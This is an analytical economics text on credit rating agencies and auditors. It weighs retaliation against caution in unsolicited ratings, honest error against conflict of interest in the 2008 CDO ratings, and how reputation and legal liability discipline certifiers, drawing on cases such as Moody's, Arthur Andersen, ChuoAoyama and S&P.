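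Gibert also shows that if borrowers can veto a paid rating, honest agencies could produce unsolicited ratings that are higher or lower on average than paid ones. Governments with unsolicited ratings tend to have higher grades than those that pay, while the pattern for companies is the reverse. A lower average for unsolicited ratings is therefore not enough to show that an agency is punishing borrowers that don't pay.

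### Jefferson County and Moody's

In 1993 a Colorado school district, Jefferson County, issued new bonds to refinance about $110 million of debt. It had used Moody's before, but this time it hired S&P and Fitch to rate them. On 20 October, about two hours after the sale began, Moody's published an article saying that nobody had asked it to rate the bonds but that it would do so after the sale. Moody's described the outlook for the district's debt as "negative", citing past underfunding by the state and a new constitutional amendment that required voters to approve some tax increases. The news service Dow Jones repeated the comment within minutes.

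The district sued in 1995. It alleged that orders stopped, several buyers cancelled, and it had to offer a higher interest rate, which cost it $769,000, or about 0.7% of the bonds' value. It also alleged that Moody's had no financial information from the district that was less than a year old, and that the article was retaliation for the district's decision to hire other agencies.

Moody's defended the article by saying it had a duty to the holders of older district bonds that it already rated (Education Week, 1996). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc* (1997), confirms that Moody's had a current rating on bonds the district had issued in 1985. The article's timing fits either discipline or retaliation. Publishing during the sale did the district the most harm, but it also warned investors while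 they could still change their minds.

The courts never decided whether Moody's had retaliated. The district court dismissed the case before trial, and the Tenth Circuit (1999), a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal. At that stage, judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether they would support a legal claim. The Tenth Circuit held that they would not, because the school district had identified no provably false statement in the article, and the US Constitution protects opinions that contain no such statement, whatever the motive. It also refused to let the school district add a claim that Moody's had broken competition law, because that claim relied on the same article.

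The US Justice Department had meanwhile begun to investigate whether Moody's used unsolicited ratings to pressure bond issuers into hiring it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Probes Rating Tactics at Moody's*. In 2001 Moody's pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents that the department had demanded in an antitrust investigation, and paid a $195,000 fine, according to the department's *Moody's Investors Service Inc. Pleads Guilty to Obstruction of Justice* (2001). Moody's did not admit in the plea to retaliating against issuers.

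### Hannover Re and Moody's

Herbert Haas, a former finance chief of the German reinsurer Hannover Re, made a more direct accusation in a 2004 *Washington Post* account, which Fulghieri and colleagues summarise. He recalled a Moody's official saying in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Hannover Re declined, and within weeks Moody's issued an unsolicited rating of Aa2, one step below S&P's. Over the next two years, Moody's lowered the rating to Aa3 and then A2 while still trying to sell its services to the company. It cut the rating again in March 2003.

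The accounts differ on how severe the last cut was. Fulghieri and colleagues describe a fall of three steps to "junk status". Hannover Re (2003) announced a two-step cut in its financial strength rating, from A2 to Baa1, which is still investment grade. The accounts may refer to different ratings, but the company's announcement is the better evidence for its financial strength rating.

Hannover Re's two statements at the time attributed Moody's view of the company to caution and limited information, and neither accused Moody's of retaliation. In December 2002, when Moody's was considering the downgrade, Hannover Re (2002) complained that the agency relied on public data, whereas S&P and A.M. Best saw confidential material such as business plans. Moody's had questioned whether the company had enough capital for its rapid growth. In March 2003 Moody's also pointed to the large sums that other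 insurers owed Hannover Re. The company replied that firms rated A or higher by S&P owed 89% of this money, and said that Moody's was too pessimistic about the whole insurance industry.

The remark that Haas recalled could have been a threat, or it could have meant that a paying client gives analysts information that might justify a better grade. Hannover Re paid S&P and A.M. Best and also shared its confidential plans with them, so their higher ratings cannot show whether the money or the information mattered.

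*Moody's Upgrade Possible For Hannover Re* (PropertyCasualty360, 2004) reports that Moody's later considered raising Hannover Re's rating from Baa1 to A3, and *Moody's upgrades Hannover Re* (Insurance Post) reports that an upgrade followed. If Hannover Re was still not paying Moody's, the upgrade is evidence against a lasting policy of punishment.

### How to tell retaliation from caution

The best test would compare companies that share private information but do not pay with similar companies that pay. Such non-paying companies exist, since under a 2011 Moody's policy for the European Union, taking part in the rating process does not by itself make a rating solicited. If caution explains the lower unsolicited ratings, the two groups should be rated equally well, but if agencies are punishing companies for not paying, the non-paying companies' ratings should still be too low.

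A downgrade soon after a client rejects a sales offer is also suspicious if the public evidence has not changed and similar companies keep their ratings. One such case could be a coincidence, so researchers would need records of many sales offers, including those that clients accepted. Internal documents could show whether the analysts knew that a client had refused to pay.

None of these tests would detect a threat that always works. In the model by Fulghieri and colleagues, good firms pay to avoid an unfavourable rating, so the published ratings contain no bias. Evidence of the threat would appear in the fees, which should rise when an agency starts to issue unsolicited ratings and fall if a regulator bans them.

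## Dishonesty or honest error in the 2008 rating failures

A low unsolicited rating can be a punishment or an honest estimate made with little information. Similarly, the agencies whose high ratings failed in 2008 may have known or suspected that those ratings were too high, or they may have believed them. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee report, Moody's and S&P gave AAA ratings to mortgage-related securities and then, from July 2007, downgraded the vast majority of them to junk. Changing who pays the agencies would help if they were dishonest, but would do little if their models were wrong.

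### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

The bottom slice of a mortgage bond absorbed the first losses on its pool of home loans, the middle slices absorbed the next, and the top slice lost money only after losses had wiped out the others. Most of a pool of risky loans could therefore earn an AAA grade. Banks then pooled the middle slices of many mortgage bonds and sliced them again to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Other CDOs contained corporate loans or bonds.

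*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reports that the share of CDOs built from other structured products rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. About 60% of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. Banks designed CDOs around the ratings. The agencies gave them free access to rating software, so banks often knew the likely result before requesting a rating (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*).

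The top slice is safe only if borrowers rarely default together. If two bonds each default with probability p, and the correlation between their defaults is ρ, the chance that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that both default is 1% if the defaults are unrelated and 10% if they always coincide. A security that loses money only when both default is therefore much safer than a single bond in the first case, but no safer in the second.

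A slightly larger example shows how much damage a modest error can do. Each deal contains ten loans, each with a 10% chance of default. The bottom slice covers the first two defaults, the middle slice the next two, and the top slice the rest. The rater assumes that defaults are unrelated. In fact, there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump, which raises each loan's chance of default to 30%. Without a slump it is 7.8%, so the average is still 10%, and the correlation between any two loans is only about 0.05.

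A bank then pools the middle slices of ten such deals. The top slice of this new security loses money only if at least five of the ten middle slices do. The grades in the table match each chance of loss to Fitch's ten-year default rates for corporate bonds, which Coval and colleagues reproduce.

| Security | Chance of loss the rater expects | True chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top slice of a loan pool | 0.16% (AAA) | 1.5% (A+) |
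| Middle slice of a loan pool | 7.0% (BBB−) | 9.5% (BB+) |
| Top slice of the repackaged middle slices | 0.03% (AAA) | 8.6% (BB+) |

The rater has judged every individual loan correctly, but the top slice of the loan pool is about nine times as risky as the rater thinks, and the top slice of the repackaged pool is about 270 times as risky. In a slump, every middle slice has a 62% chance of loss at the same time, so pooling ten of them gives investors little protection.

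Coval and colleagues found the same contrast when they simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Doubling the bonds' default probability from 5% to 10% reduced the expected payoff of the original top slice by 0.01% but halved that of a repackaged slice initially rated AAA. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.4 pushed the repackaged slice deep into junk. They assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, so the simulation leaves out the effect of a national slump.

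### What each explanation predicts

An agency makes an honest error when it reports what it concludes from its evidence, but the evidence or the method is wrong. Under the conflict-of-interest explanation, the agency inflates the grade, or chooses a method because it will win business.

| | Honest error | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both, unless everyone shares one mistaken belief | Mostly upward |
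| Adjustments to the model's result | Reflect real features of the deal and improve accuracy | Follow pressure from clients or rivals and reduce accuracy |
| Errors across products | Largest where products are new and hard to rate | Largest where fees are highest |

The direction of the errors is weak evidence of dishonesty in this case. An agency that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising would have overrated almost every mortgage security. Rating shopping can also make honest errors look one-sided.

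Comparing products doesn't separate dishonesty from honest error either, because structured products, which supplied 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, were also harder to rate. Adjustments to the model are more informative, because researchers can compare an agency's published grade with the grade its own method supported.

### The evidence for conflict

Griffin and Tang's study of upward adjustments covers 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, using data from one of the three main agencies. On average, the agency's model supported an AAA grade for 63.4% of a deal, but the agency gave that grade to 75.5%. It adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases.

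Features that the model left out, such as insurance or an experienced manager, explained almost none of the rating committee's adjustments, although they could have been honest reasons to overrule it. The fifth of deals with the lowest AAA share in the model received an extra 26.8 percentage points, while the fifth with the highest share had almost no adjustment. A committee that simply distrusted extreme results would also have lowered the highest shares. Larger adjustments were followed by more downgrades, so the committee's judgement made the ratings less accurate.

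Griffin and Tang could not rule out that the adjustments had a good reason their data did not record. Their figures also show that the adjustments cannot explain most of the collapse.

| What the CDO contained | Deals | Average increase in AAA share, in percentage points | AAA slices downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 393 | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | 373 | 8.1 | 78.6% |
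| Corporate and other bonds | 96 | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Slices of other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 | 63.0% |

CDOs of mortgage bonds received the smallest adjustments and the most downgrades. If a conflict of interest caused their failure, it must have done so mainly by influencing the rating model rather than the adjustments.

Some evidence points to dishonesty. Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, a review of research on the crisis, reports that agencies assumed default correlations of only 0.01 to 0.02 for CDOs. Reasonable methods applied to pre-crisis data would have given higher figures. S&P's staff also used more favourable assumptions when they first rated a CDO than those used later by its monitoring department, which had less reason to worry about winning business. Griffin has been a paid consultant to the US Justice Department and others on these issues, so the review is not neutral, but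 much of the research it covers is by other people.

Agencies also seem to have responded to each other. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that Moody's and S&P often disagreed about a CDO's correlations and even the quality of its assets, yet typically rated the same share of the deal AAA. An agency tended to raise its result when its rival's assumptions were more lenient.

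AAA slices rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping alone explained the failures, the slices with one rating should have done worse, because some of their issuers would have been hiding an unfavorable second rating. Griffin and Tang mention research on mortgage-heavy CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that found slices with one rating did do worse, so both shopping and matching may have occurred.

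The Senate subcommittee's investigators spent more than a year on the agencies and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from Moody's and S&P. They blamed the inaccurate ratings on the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models and too few staff. The documents also show what some staff thought at the time. In a May 2004 email, an exhibit for the subcommittee's 2010 hearing, an S&P employee reported losing a large mortgage deal to Moody's because S&P had asked for a bigger cushion against losses. The employee wanted S&P to address the problem before future deals.

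Internal emails from the rating agencies prove that commercial pressure reached people who influenced rating standards. Investigators chose these from a huge collection because they were interesting, so the emails cannot show how many ratings the pressure changed. The Senate subcommittee listed bad models and too few staff, as well as conflicts of interest, among the causes of the failures.

### The evidence for honest error

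Rating models estimate the risk of new loans from the record of old ones. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that this record became misleading because lenders changed their behaviour. They studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006.

A lender that keeps a loan cares about everything that affects repayment, including what it learns by talking to the borrower, whereas one that sells the loan cares mainly about what it must report to investors, such as the borrower's credit score. As lenders sold more of their loans, they paid less attention to unreported information, so borrowers with the same credit score became riskier. A model fitted to the earlier loans predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially where the unreported information mattered most.

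This produces errors in one direction even when the rater is honest. Lenders and banks made these errors worse by misreporting the facts they did disclose. In research that Griffin reviews, 48.8% of loans in mortgage bonds without government backing had an inflated valuation, an undisclosed second loan, or a false claim that the owner would live in the house. The agencies fed these data into their models. But they had some warning, since Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with many poorly documented loans did worse than their ratings implied in every year of their sample.

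Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reject the idea that financial insiders knowingly deceived outsiders. They argue that borrowers and investors made reasonable decisions given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. Many banks acted as if they shared those beliefs. Coval and colleagues note that investment banks were left with hundreds of billions of dollars of poor-quality assets when the market collapsed.

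Forecasts by the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2005 support the honest-error explanation. Its analysts estimated that subprime loans would lose about 17% of their value in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but they gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. Econlib (2013) observed that the analysts had correctly answered the hard question of how falling prices would affect their investments, but had misjudged whether prices would fall.

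The same forecast weakens the defence of repackaged debt. The cushion beneath the AAA bonds in a typical mortgage deal was 5% to 20%, so without the deal's other protections, a 17% loss would have consumed most or all of it. CDOs made from the middle slices would have failed too. On Fitch's figures, an AAA corporate bond has a 0.19% chance of default over ten years, so a rater who accepted Lehman's 5% probability for the meltdown could not honestly have given an AAA grade to a security that would fail in it. The defence holds only if the agencies thought a fall in prices was far less likely than Lehman did, or never considered it.

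Fitch may never have properly considered a fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call in March 2007, when Fitch's staff said that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. They said the model would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, and that the damage might reach AA or AAA slices. Fitch's staff were apparently still confident in the ratings.

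The top slices of ordinary mortgage bonds held up much better than their reputation suggests. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed bonds without government backing that banks had issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average, and AAA slices of subprime deals had done particularly well. Low interest rates and government support after the crash probably helped, so the small losses do not prove that the ratings were right when the agencies issued them. An average loss of 2.3% is also high for bonds that investors bought as almost riskless, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the agencies passed off worthless bonds as safe ones.

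CDOs made from mortgage bonds did far worse. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated that investors would eventually lose $420 billion of the $641 billion they had put into them. That figure covers every slice, but when AAA slices make up most of a deal, a two-thirds loss must reach well into them.

### Honest mistakes that nobody wanted to correct

The same rating can involve both honest error and dishonesty. An agency may make an honest mistake and then leave it in place because it would lose business by correcting it.

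Suppose a rating agency's new model makes ten deals look too risky and ten look too safe. Banks object to the ten harsh ratings and threaten to use another agency, so the agency checks them and corrects eight. Nobody complains about the lenient ratings, so it finds and corrects only two. Eight lenient mistakes and two harsh ones remain, even though every mistake was honest and every correction was right.

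Griffin describes facts that S&P and Moody's accepted in later settlements with the Justice Department. S&P delayed the release of a tougher CDO model because it was concerned about losing business. At Moody's, where staff were testing a better method for correlated mortgage bonds, an analyst warned that "the correlations will be a big problem" because AAA grades would become harder to achieve. The Senate subcommittee also found that both agencies had revised their models by 2006 but did not use the revised models to re-examine securities they had already rated.

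The clearest case is a mistake that Griffin and Tang found in the agency's default standard. Before April 2007, only about 1% of the AAA slices in their sample met the agency's published standard for AAA, and over 90% met only the standard for AA. Below investment grade, the agency was stricter than its published standard, which would be odd if it were trying to please clients. Griffin calls this a modelling error. From April 2007 the agency applied the correct standard to most new CDOs, but it kept using the old one when it reviewed existing deals. Correcting those ratings would have meant downgrading securities that investors already held.

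The mixed account does not explain the adjustments to CDO ratings. If banks had only persuaded the agency to correct ratings that were too low, the adjusted ratings would have been more accurate than the model's, but they were less accurate. Some clients must therefore have obtained higher ratings than their deals deserved.

A fuller test would need the agencies' own records of when staff discovered each mistake, whether it made ratings too high or too low, and how long they took to fix it. If lenient mistakes consistently took longer to fix than harsh ones of similar size and difficulty, that would be strong evidence that commercial interest influenced the corrections.

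### Mortgage bonds and repackaged debt

Honest error explains most of the rating failures among the AAA slices of ordinary mortgage bonds. Lenders supplied worse loans and false data, many people misjudged house prices, and the eventual losses were modest. Conflicts of interest probably contributed too, because Ashcraft and colleagues found that rating standards slipped from 2005 to 2007, even judged by information available at the time.

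The case for conflict of interest is much stronger for CDOs made from mortgage bonds. Their ratings depended on a very low default correlation, and the agencies had commercial reasons not to look for a higher one. The evidence shows that some analysts knew of weaknesses in the models and rated the deals anyway. In an email that Coval and colleagues quote, an analyst worried that a model missed half of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The evidence does not show that most analysts expected the securities to fail.

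CDOs of corporate loans received the largest upward adjustments, but far fewer of their AAA slices had been downgraded by July 2009, when the agencies were still reviewing them. Their ratings may have been more inflated, relative to the agency's model, than those of the mortgage CDOs that collapsed, so a low failure rate is poor evidence that a certifier was honest.

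## Whether certifiers lose business after a public failure

The rating agencies' mistakes became public in 2007 and 2008, when securities they had graded AAA fell to junk. Under the basic reputation condition, the prospect of such a failure keeps a certifier honest only if the failure would reduce its future profit. A scandal can have four effects, and only two directly reduce the certifier's income.

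| Effect | Who bears the loss | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' share prices fall | The clients' shareholders | Other bad news in the same days |
| Clients leave | The certifier | The certifier became strict, or is about to close |
| Fees fall | The certifier | Weak demand across the whole market |
| Users stop relying on the certificate | Users, who lose a source of information | Users have found a better source |

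These effects need not occur together. If a rule requires a certificate, clients may keep paying for one that users no longer believe. Clients' share prices can also fall when nobody doubts the certifier's work. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the auditor, so an audit also serves as a kind of insurance. *The Insurance Hypothesis* examines this idea using KPMG's clients. A scandal that threatens to bankrupt the auditor makes this insurance less valuable.

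Most of the evidence concerns share prices and departing clients, and less is known about fees. After staff at KPMG in the United States obtained advance notice of which audits a regulator would inspect, the firm's audit fees do not seem to have changed, but its income from other work fell at the clients whose names became public.

### Arthur Andersen after Enron

On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. In *Shredded Reputation*, Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell over the next three days, and that shares in clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell more. Clients lost an average of $37.1 million in market value, or about $10.5 billion across 284 clients. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lost faith in Andersen's audits.

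*The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) attributes the fall to other news. Oil prices dropped sharply in the same few days, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of the other large auditors. These two facts explain why Andersen's clients did worse than other companies, and why those in Houston, the centre of the US oil industry, did worst. Nelson and colleagues also found little sign of a reputation effect around two other events in the scandal. The $10.5 billion is therefore poor evidence of what a lost reputation costs.

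Andersen lost all its audit clients, but mostly because of its indictment rather than the damage to its reputation. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the clients in its sample stayed until prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. A convicted firm may not audit companies registered with the SEC, so from then on clients had to plan for Andersen's closure whatever they thought of its work. Many of them were also in the middle of their annual audits when the firm's document shredding became public, which made it awkward to leave sooner.

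Reputation may still have influenced which clients left first. Clients with more press coverage, more analysts and more institutional shareholders moved earlier, mostly to another large firm. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites research that found Andersen had begun to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, before Enron's problems became public. By then, Andersen's failed audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management were well known. But those audits had led to expensive claims against Andersen, so clients and their investors had a financial reason to worry as well.

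### Germany and Japan, where investors rarely sued

Researchers can isolate the effect of reputation more easily in countries where auditors have little to fear from lawsuits. German law, for example, capped damages at fairly low amounts when an accounting scandal broke at ComROAD, a listed company that KPMG had audited. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that shares in KPMG's other clients lost 3% around the main events of the scandal. The fall was larger for companies likely to need a good audit.

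More clients than usual left KPMG in 2002, the year of the scandal. Most were small companies that had recently gone public, like ComROAD. Skinner and Srinivasan point out that KPMG may have dropped some of these clients because they were risky, so those departures may not have been punishment for the scandal.

Japan provides a clearer test. ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), was one of the country's largest auditors. In April 2005 its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three ChuoAoyama auditors later pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator ordered the firm to stop auditing for two months from July. PwC renamed the firm Misuzu, set up a smaller affiliate called Aarata, and promised that Aarata would meet higher standards.

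| Financial year, ending in March | Listed clients of ChuoAoyama and its two successors |
|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 471 |
| 2005–06 | 469 |
| 2006–07 | 362 |
| 2007–08 | 75 |

The fall from 469 to 362 is the best evidence that clients care about an auditor's reputation. ChuoAoyama's client turnover rose to 23.7% that year, while the rate at other large firms was usually about 1%. Large companies and those with good growth prospects were the most likely to leave. Companies whose president or chairman was among the ten largest shareholders were less likely to leave, perhaps because such owners had less need to reassure outside investors. The last fall in the table can't be interpreted the same way, because by then a second accounting scandal had led PwC to close Misuzu.

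In Japan individual partners sign audit reports, so Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether clients were following their auditors to new firms. None of the clients that moved to a rival in 2006 kept a signatory from the year before. Among those that moved after the closure in 2007, between 27% and 54% did, depending on the new firm. The clients that left in 2006 seem to have wanted different auditors, while many of those that left in 2007 seem to have moved only because their audit firm had closed.

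Yet ChuoAoyama's clients underperformed the market by an average of only 0.15% a day across 11 events in the scandal. The news came out over about two years, which makes a reaction hard to detect. Even so, a certifier can lose nearly a quarter of its clients without any clear effect on the share prices of the rest, so share prices are a doubtful measure of reputational discipline.

ChuoAoyama's clients left only after the regulator acted. Between the first revelations and the spring of 2006, prosecutors arrested Kanebo executives and ChuoAoyama auditors and searched the audit firm's offices, and its board resigned, but it had almost as many clients as before. ChuoAoyama and one of its predecessors had already been implicated in three other frauds. The two-month suspension made leaving easier, because the law required clients to find another auditor for that period anyway. About two-thirds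 of them still went back to ChuoAoyama when the suspension ended, including 99 that had not hired a temporary replacement.

### Credit raters after 2008

The credit rating agencies failed on a far larger scale than ChuoAoyama, but together they kept almost all of their market. In the year to mid-2012, Moody's, S&P and Fitch accounted for 96% of all ratings by agencies registered with the SEC, and for 91% of ratings of asset-backed securities, the category closest to the failures (Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012)). In Europe, where regulators had tried to encourage smaller agencies, the three still had 92% of the market for paid ratings more than a decade after the crisis (Jones's *'Big Three' credit rating firms maintain iron grip in Europe* (2023)). Reuters' *Big Three credit rating agencies maintain dominance in Europe* gives shares of 48.6%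 for S&P, 31.5% for Moody's and 10.2% for Fitch.

Moody's profits fell from about $700 million in 2007 to $460 million in 2008, then recovered, reaching $2.1 billion in 2024. Banks almost stopped issuing structured products in 2008, so agencies had few to rate, and the fall doesn't show that clients punished Moody's. The 2024 figure overstates the recovery in its ratings business, since nearly half of Moody's revenue now comes from selling data and analysis. But there is no sign of the lasting loss that the basic reputation condition requires.

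The order among the agencies has changed more than their combined share. *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch was the leading rater of both asset-backed securities and mortgage securities without government backing in the second quarter of 2026. Fitch had also given high ratings to mortgage securities that failed, so its lead is weak evidence that issuers or investors rewarded a better record.

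Rules that refer to ratings help explain why the agencies kept their business. Suppose a bank must hold $8 of its own capital against a $100 bond, but only $1.60 if the bond has a top grade, and that capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money. The grade then saves the bank 64 cents a year, so the bank will accept a lower interest rate on the bond, even if it thinks the grade is worthless as a guide to risk. The issuer will therefore pay an agency for the grade.

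Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, found evidence of this demand in the commercial mortgage market. In 2002, a US rule change cut the capital that banks had to hold against highly rated commercial mortgage securities. Interest rates on securities rated AAA and AA then fell relative to those on corporate bonds, but rates on lower grades, which the change did not affect, did not fall similarly.

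Private contracts, like regulation, can sustain demand for ratings. Many funds promise their investors that they will buy only bonds rated above a certain grade. In 2010 Congress told US regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, but it could not remove them from these contracts. Regulators took years to rewrite the rules, so the agencies' large market share in 2012 does not show how much of their business depended on regulation.

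### How S&P lost a market and won part of it back

Rules protect the demand for ratings in general, but not a single agency that fails while its rivals do not. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020) studies what happened when S&P lost its business in one part of the commercial mortgage market. The details come from its earlier version, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (2016).

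Commercial mortgage securities are bonds backed by loans on offices, shops and other business property. About a third of the deals at the time were "fusion" deals, which mix a few large loans with many small ones. In December 2010 S&P changed how it measured whether a property's income could cover its loan payments, and the new method tended to allow smaller cushions against losses. Its published reports still showed figures from the old method. In July 2011, after investors asked about the method, S&P discovered the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a nearly complete $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal, which then stalled for weeks.

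Issuers stopped hiring S&P for fusion deals, though it kept rating other kinds of commercial mortgage security. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria for fusion deals, which some investors considered lenient, and issuers began hiring it for these deals again that month.

Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same slices of the same deals. From January 2008 to July 2011, the agencies agreed on every slice of the fusion deals. Afterwards, S&P's ratings averaged about a tenth of a step higher than its rivals', or a fifth to a quarter of a step higher excluding slices that every agency rated AAA. S&P was more generous only to issuers with a large market share and on large deals, and its ratings of other commercial mortgage securities did not change relative to its rivals'.

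S&P recovered part of its lost share. Its shortfall against Moody's and Fitch was about 28 percentage points smaller after mid-2012 than during the previous year. Baghai and Becker could not confirm that higher ratings caused the recovery, because S&P may also have cut its fees. They judged the generosity of S&P's ratings by comparing them with other agencies' ratings, not with later defaults, so their results do not prove that S&P's ratings were less accurate.

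The case fits poorly with models in which reputation moves in cycles. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency that has lost trust becomes stricter to win it back, but S&P became more generous, probably because it needed to regain the confidence of issuers, who choose the agency, more than that of investors. Some investors remained wary. When JP Morgan hired S&P for its first deal under the new criteria, it also hired three other agencies, which some investors took as an attempt to calm doubts about S&P.

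It is also unclear why S&P was punished. Investors had reason to object to its misleading reports, but issuers also had reason to object that it had stopped the Goldman Sachs deal at the last minute, even though this was the more cautious choice once it had found the problem. S&P might have kept its clients if it had kept quiet and let the deal close.

Losing clients is evidence of reputational discipline only if they leave because the certifier was lax. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares the hiring of agencies for commercial mortgage deals to an auction in which each agency's bid is the standard it would require for an AAA rating. The strictest bidder tends to lose. To interpret a fall in a certifier's business, researchers therefore need to know where the clients went. Clients that move to an easier certifier are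 punishing the old one for its honesty, but ChuoAoyama's clients mostly moved to other large firms with better reputations.

### Why some failures cost more than others

The earlier example, in which a certifier earns 10 per period, δ is 0.9 and the chance of detection is 50%, shows roughly how much these differences matter.

| What the certifier loses if users catch it lying | Largest gain from lying that it will refuse |
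|---|---|
| All its business, for good | 45 |
| 23% of its business for good, as at ChuoAoyama before its closure | 10 |
| All its business for one period, followed by a full recovery | 4.5 |

A certifier loses more business after a failure when more of its rivals remain credible. In 2011 only S&P had made the mistake, so issuers could turn to Moody's and Fitch. In 2008 all three had failed together, so an issuer would not have gained a more trusted rating by switching between them. Certifiers that use similar methods and make the same mistakes therefore have some protection against losing business.

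A market can also have too few certifiers for regulators to punish one severely. Four firms collected over 94% of the audit fees of US public companies in 2010, according to *Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013). The paper estimates that losing one of the four would cost companies $1.2–1.8 billion a year in lost choice and another $0.3–0.5 billion in higher fees. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, but the Justice Department did not indict it, probably because prosecutors feared concentrating the market further. Andersen's collapse may have shown the remaining auditors that a scandal can destroy a firm, but it also made the authorities less willing to let another one fail.

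Switching costs slow the loss of clients after a failure. A new auditor has to learn how a company works, and about 95% of US public companies rehire their auditor each year. In a survey of large companies for GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003), half of the 159 respondents had used the same auditor for at least ten years. Bond issuers choose rating agencies again for each deal, so S&P could lose a whole segment at once and start to win it back a year later. However, large companies can also leave an auditor quickly. In 2017 the telecoms company BT ended a 33-year relationship with PwC after an accounting scandal, and more than ten large companies dropped KPMG's South African firm within three months, as Sustainalytics reported.

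Whether clients leave also depends on whether they need users to believe the certificate or only need to have one. A company that plans to sell shares needs investors to believe its accounts, which may be why the most visible companies left Andersen sooner and large companies were more likely to leave ChuoAoyama. A bank selling a security to funds that are allowed to buy only AAA bonds has less reason to care whether investors doubt the rating.

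Because regulators often start the punishment, it is hard to measure what clients would have done on their own. EY's German firm had approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Commerzbank and some other large clients switched auditors. In 2023 the German audit regulator barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. A firm under such a ban will lose market share as old contracts end, even if companies still want to hire it. EY remains one of the world's four largest audit firms.

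## Legal liability compared with reputation

A certifier that keeps its clients after a failure may still have to pay the people who relied on its certificate. Legal liability could therefore encourage a certifier to be honest where reputation does not.

| | Loss of reputation | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Users or clients who go elsewhere | Investors, victims, regulators or prosecutors |
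| What they must prove | Nothing, because suspicion is enough | Fraud, carelessness or a false statement, depending on the law |
| How soon it comes | Within days of a visible failure, or never | Usually after years |
| How large it is | At most, the certifier's future profit | At most, its assets and insurance |
| Whether it separates error from dishonesty | Poorly, because users see mainly results | Better, if a court obtains internal documents, but a settlement may leave the question open |

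### Adding damages to the reputation condition

Under the basic reputation condition, a certifier refuses to lie if it would gain no more than the profit it expects to lose. Suppose that a lie also leads to damages D with probability s, and that the certifier pays them t years later. If each period lasts a year, the condition becomes

g ≤ qδπ/(1−δ) + sδᵗD.

In the earlier example, reputation alone led the certifier to refuse any gain up to 45. A 20% chance of paying damages of 100 after five years adds an expected cost of about 12 in today's terms, which raises that limit to about 57.

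A lawsuit can add more than this if it uncovers evidence. If it raises the chance that users discover the lie from 50% to 60%, the expected loss of reputation rises by 9. But a certifier ruined by scandal no longer earns profits, so it can pay damages only from its assets. If these are only 30, the threat of damages adds about 3.5 instead of 12. Users who expect compensation may also check certificates less carefully, which makes lies harder to discover.

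### When liability makes reports too cautious

Raters can also be held liable for honest reports, because some products fail despite deserving a good rating. The penalties usually fall on ratings that were too high, since investors rarely sue over ratings that were too low. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) discusses a model by Goel and Thakor in which greater liability may lead raters to investigate more thoroughly or simply to lower their ratings.

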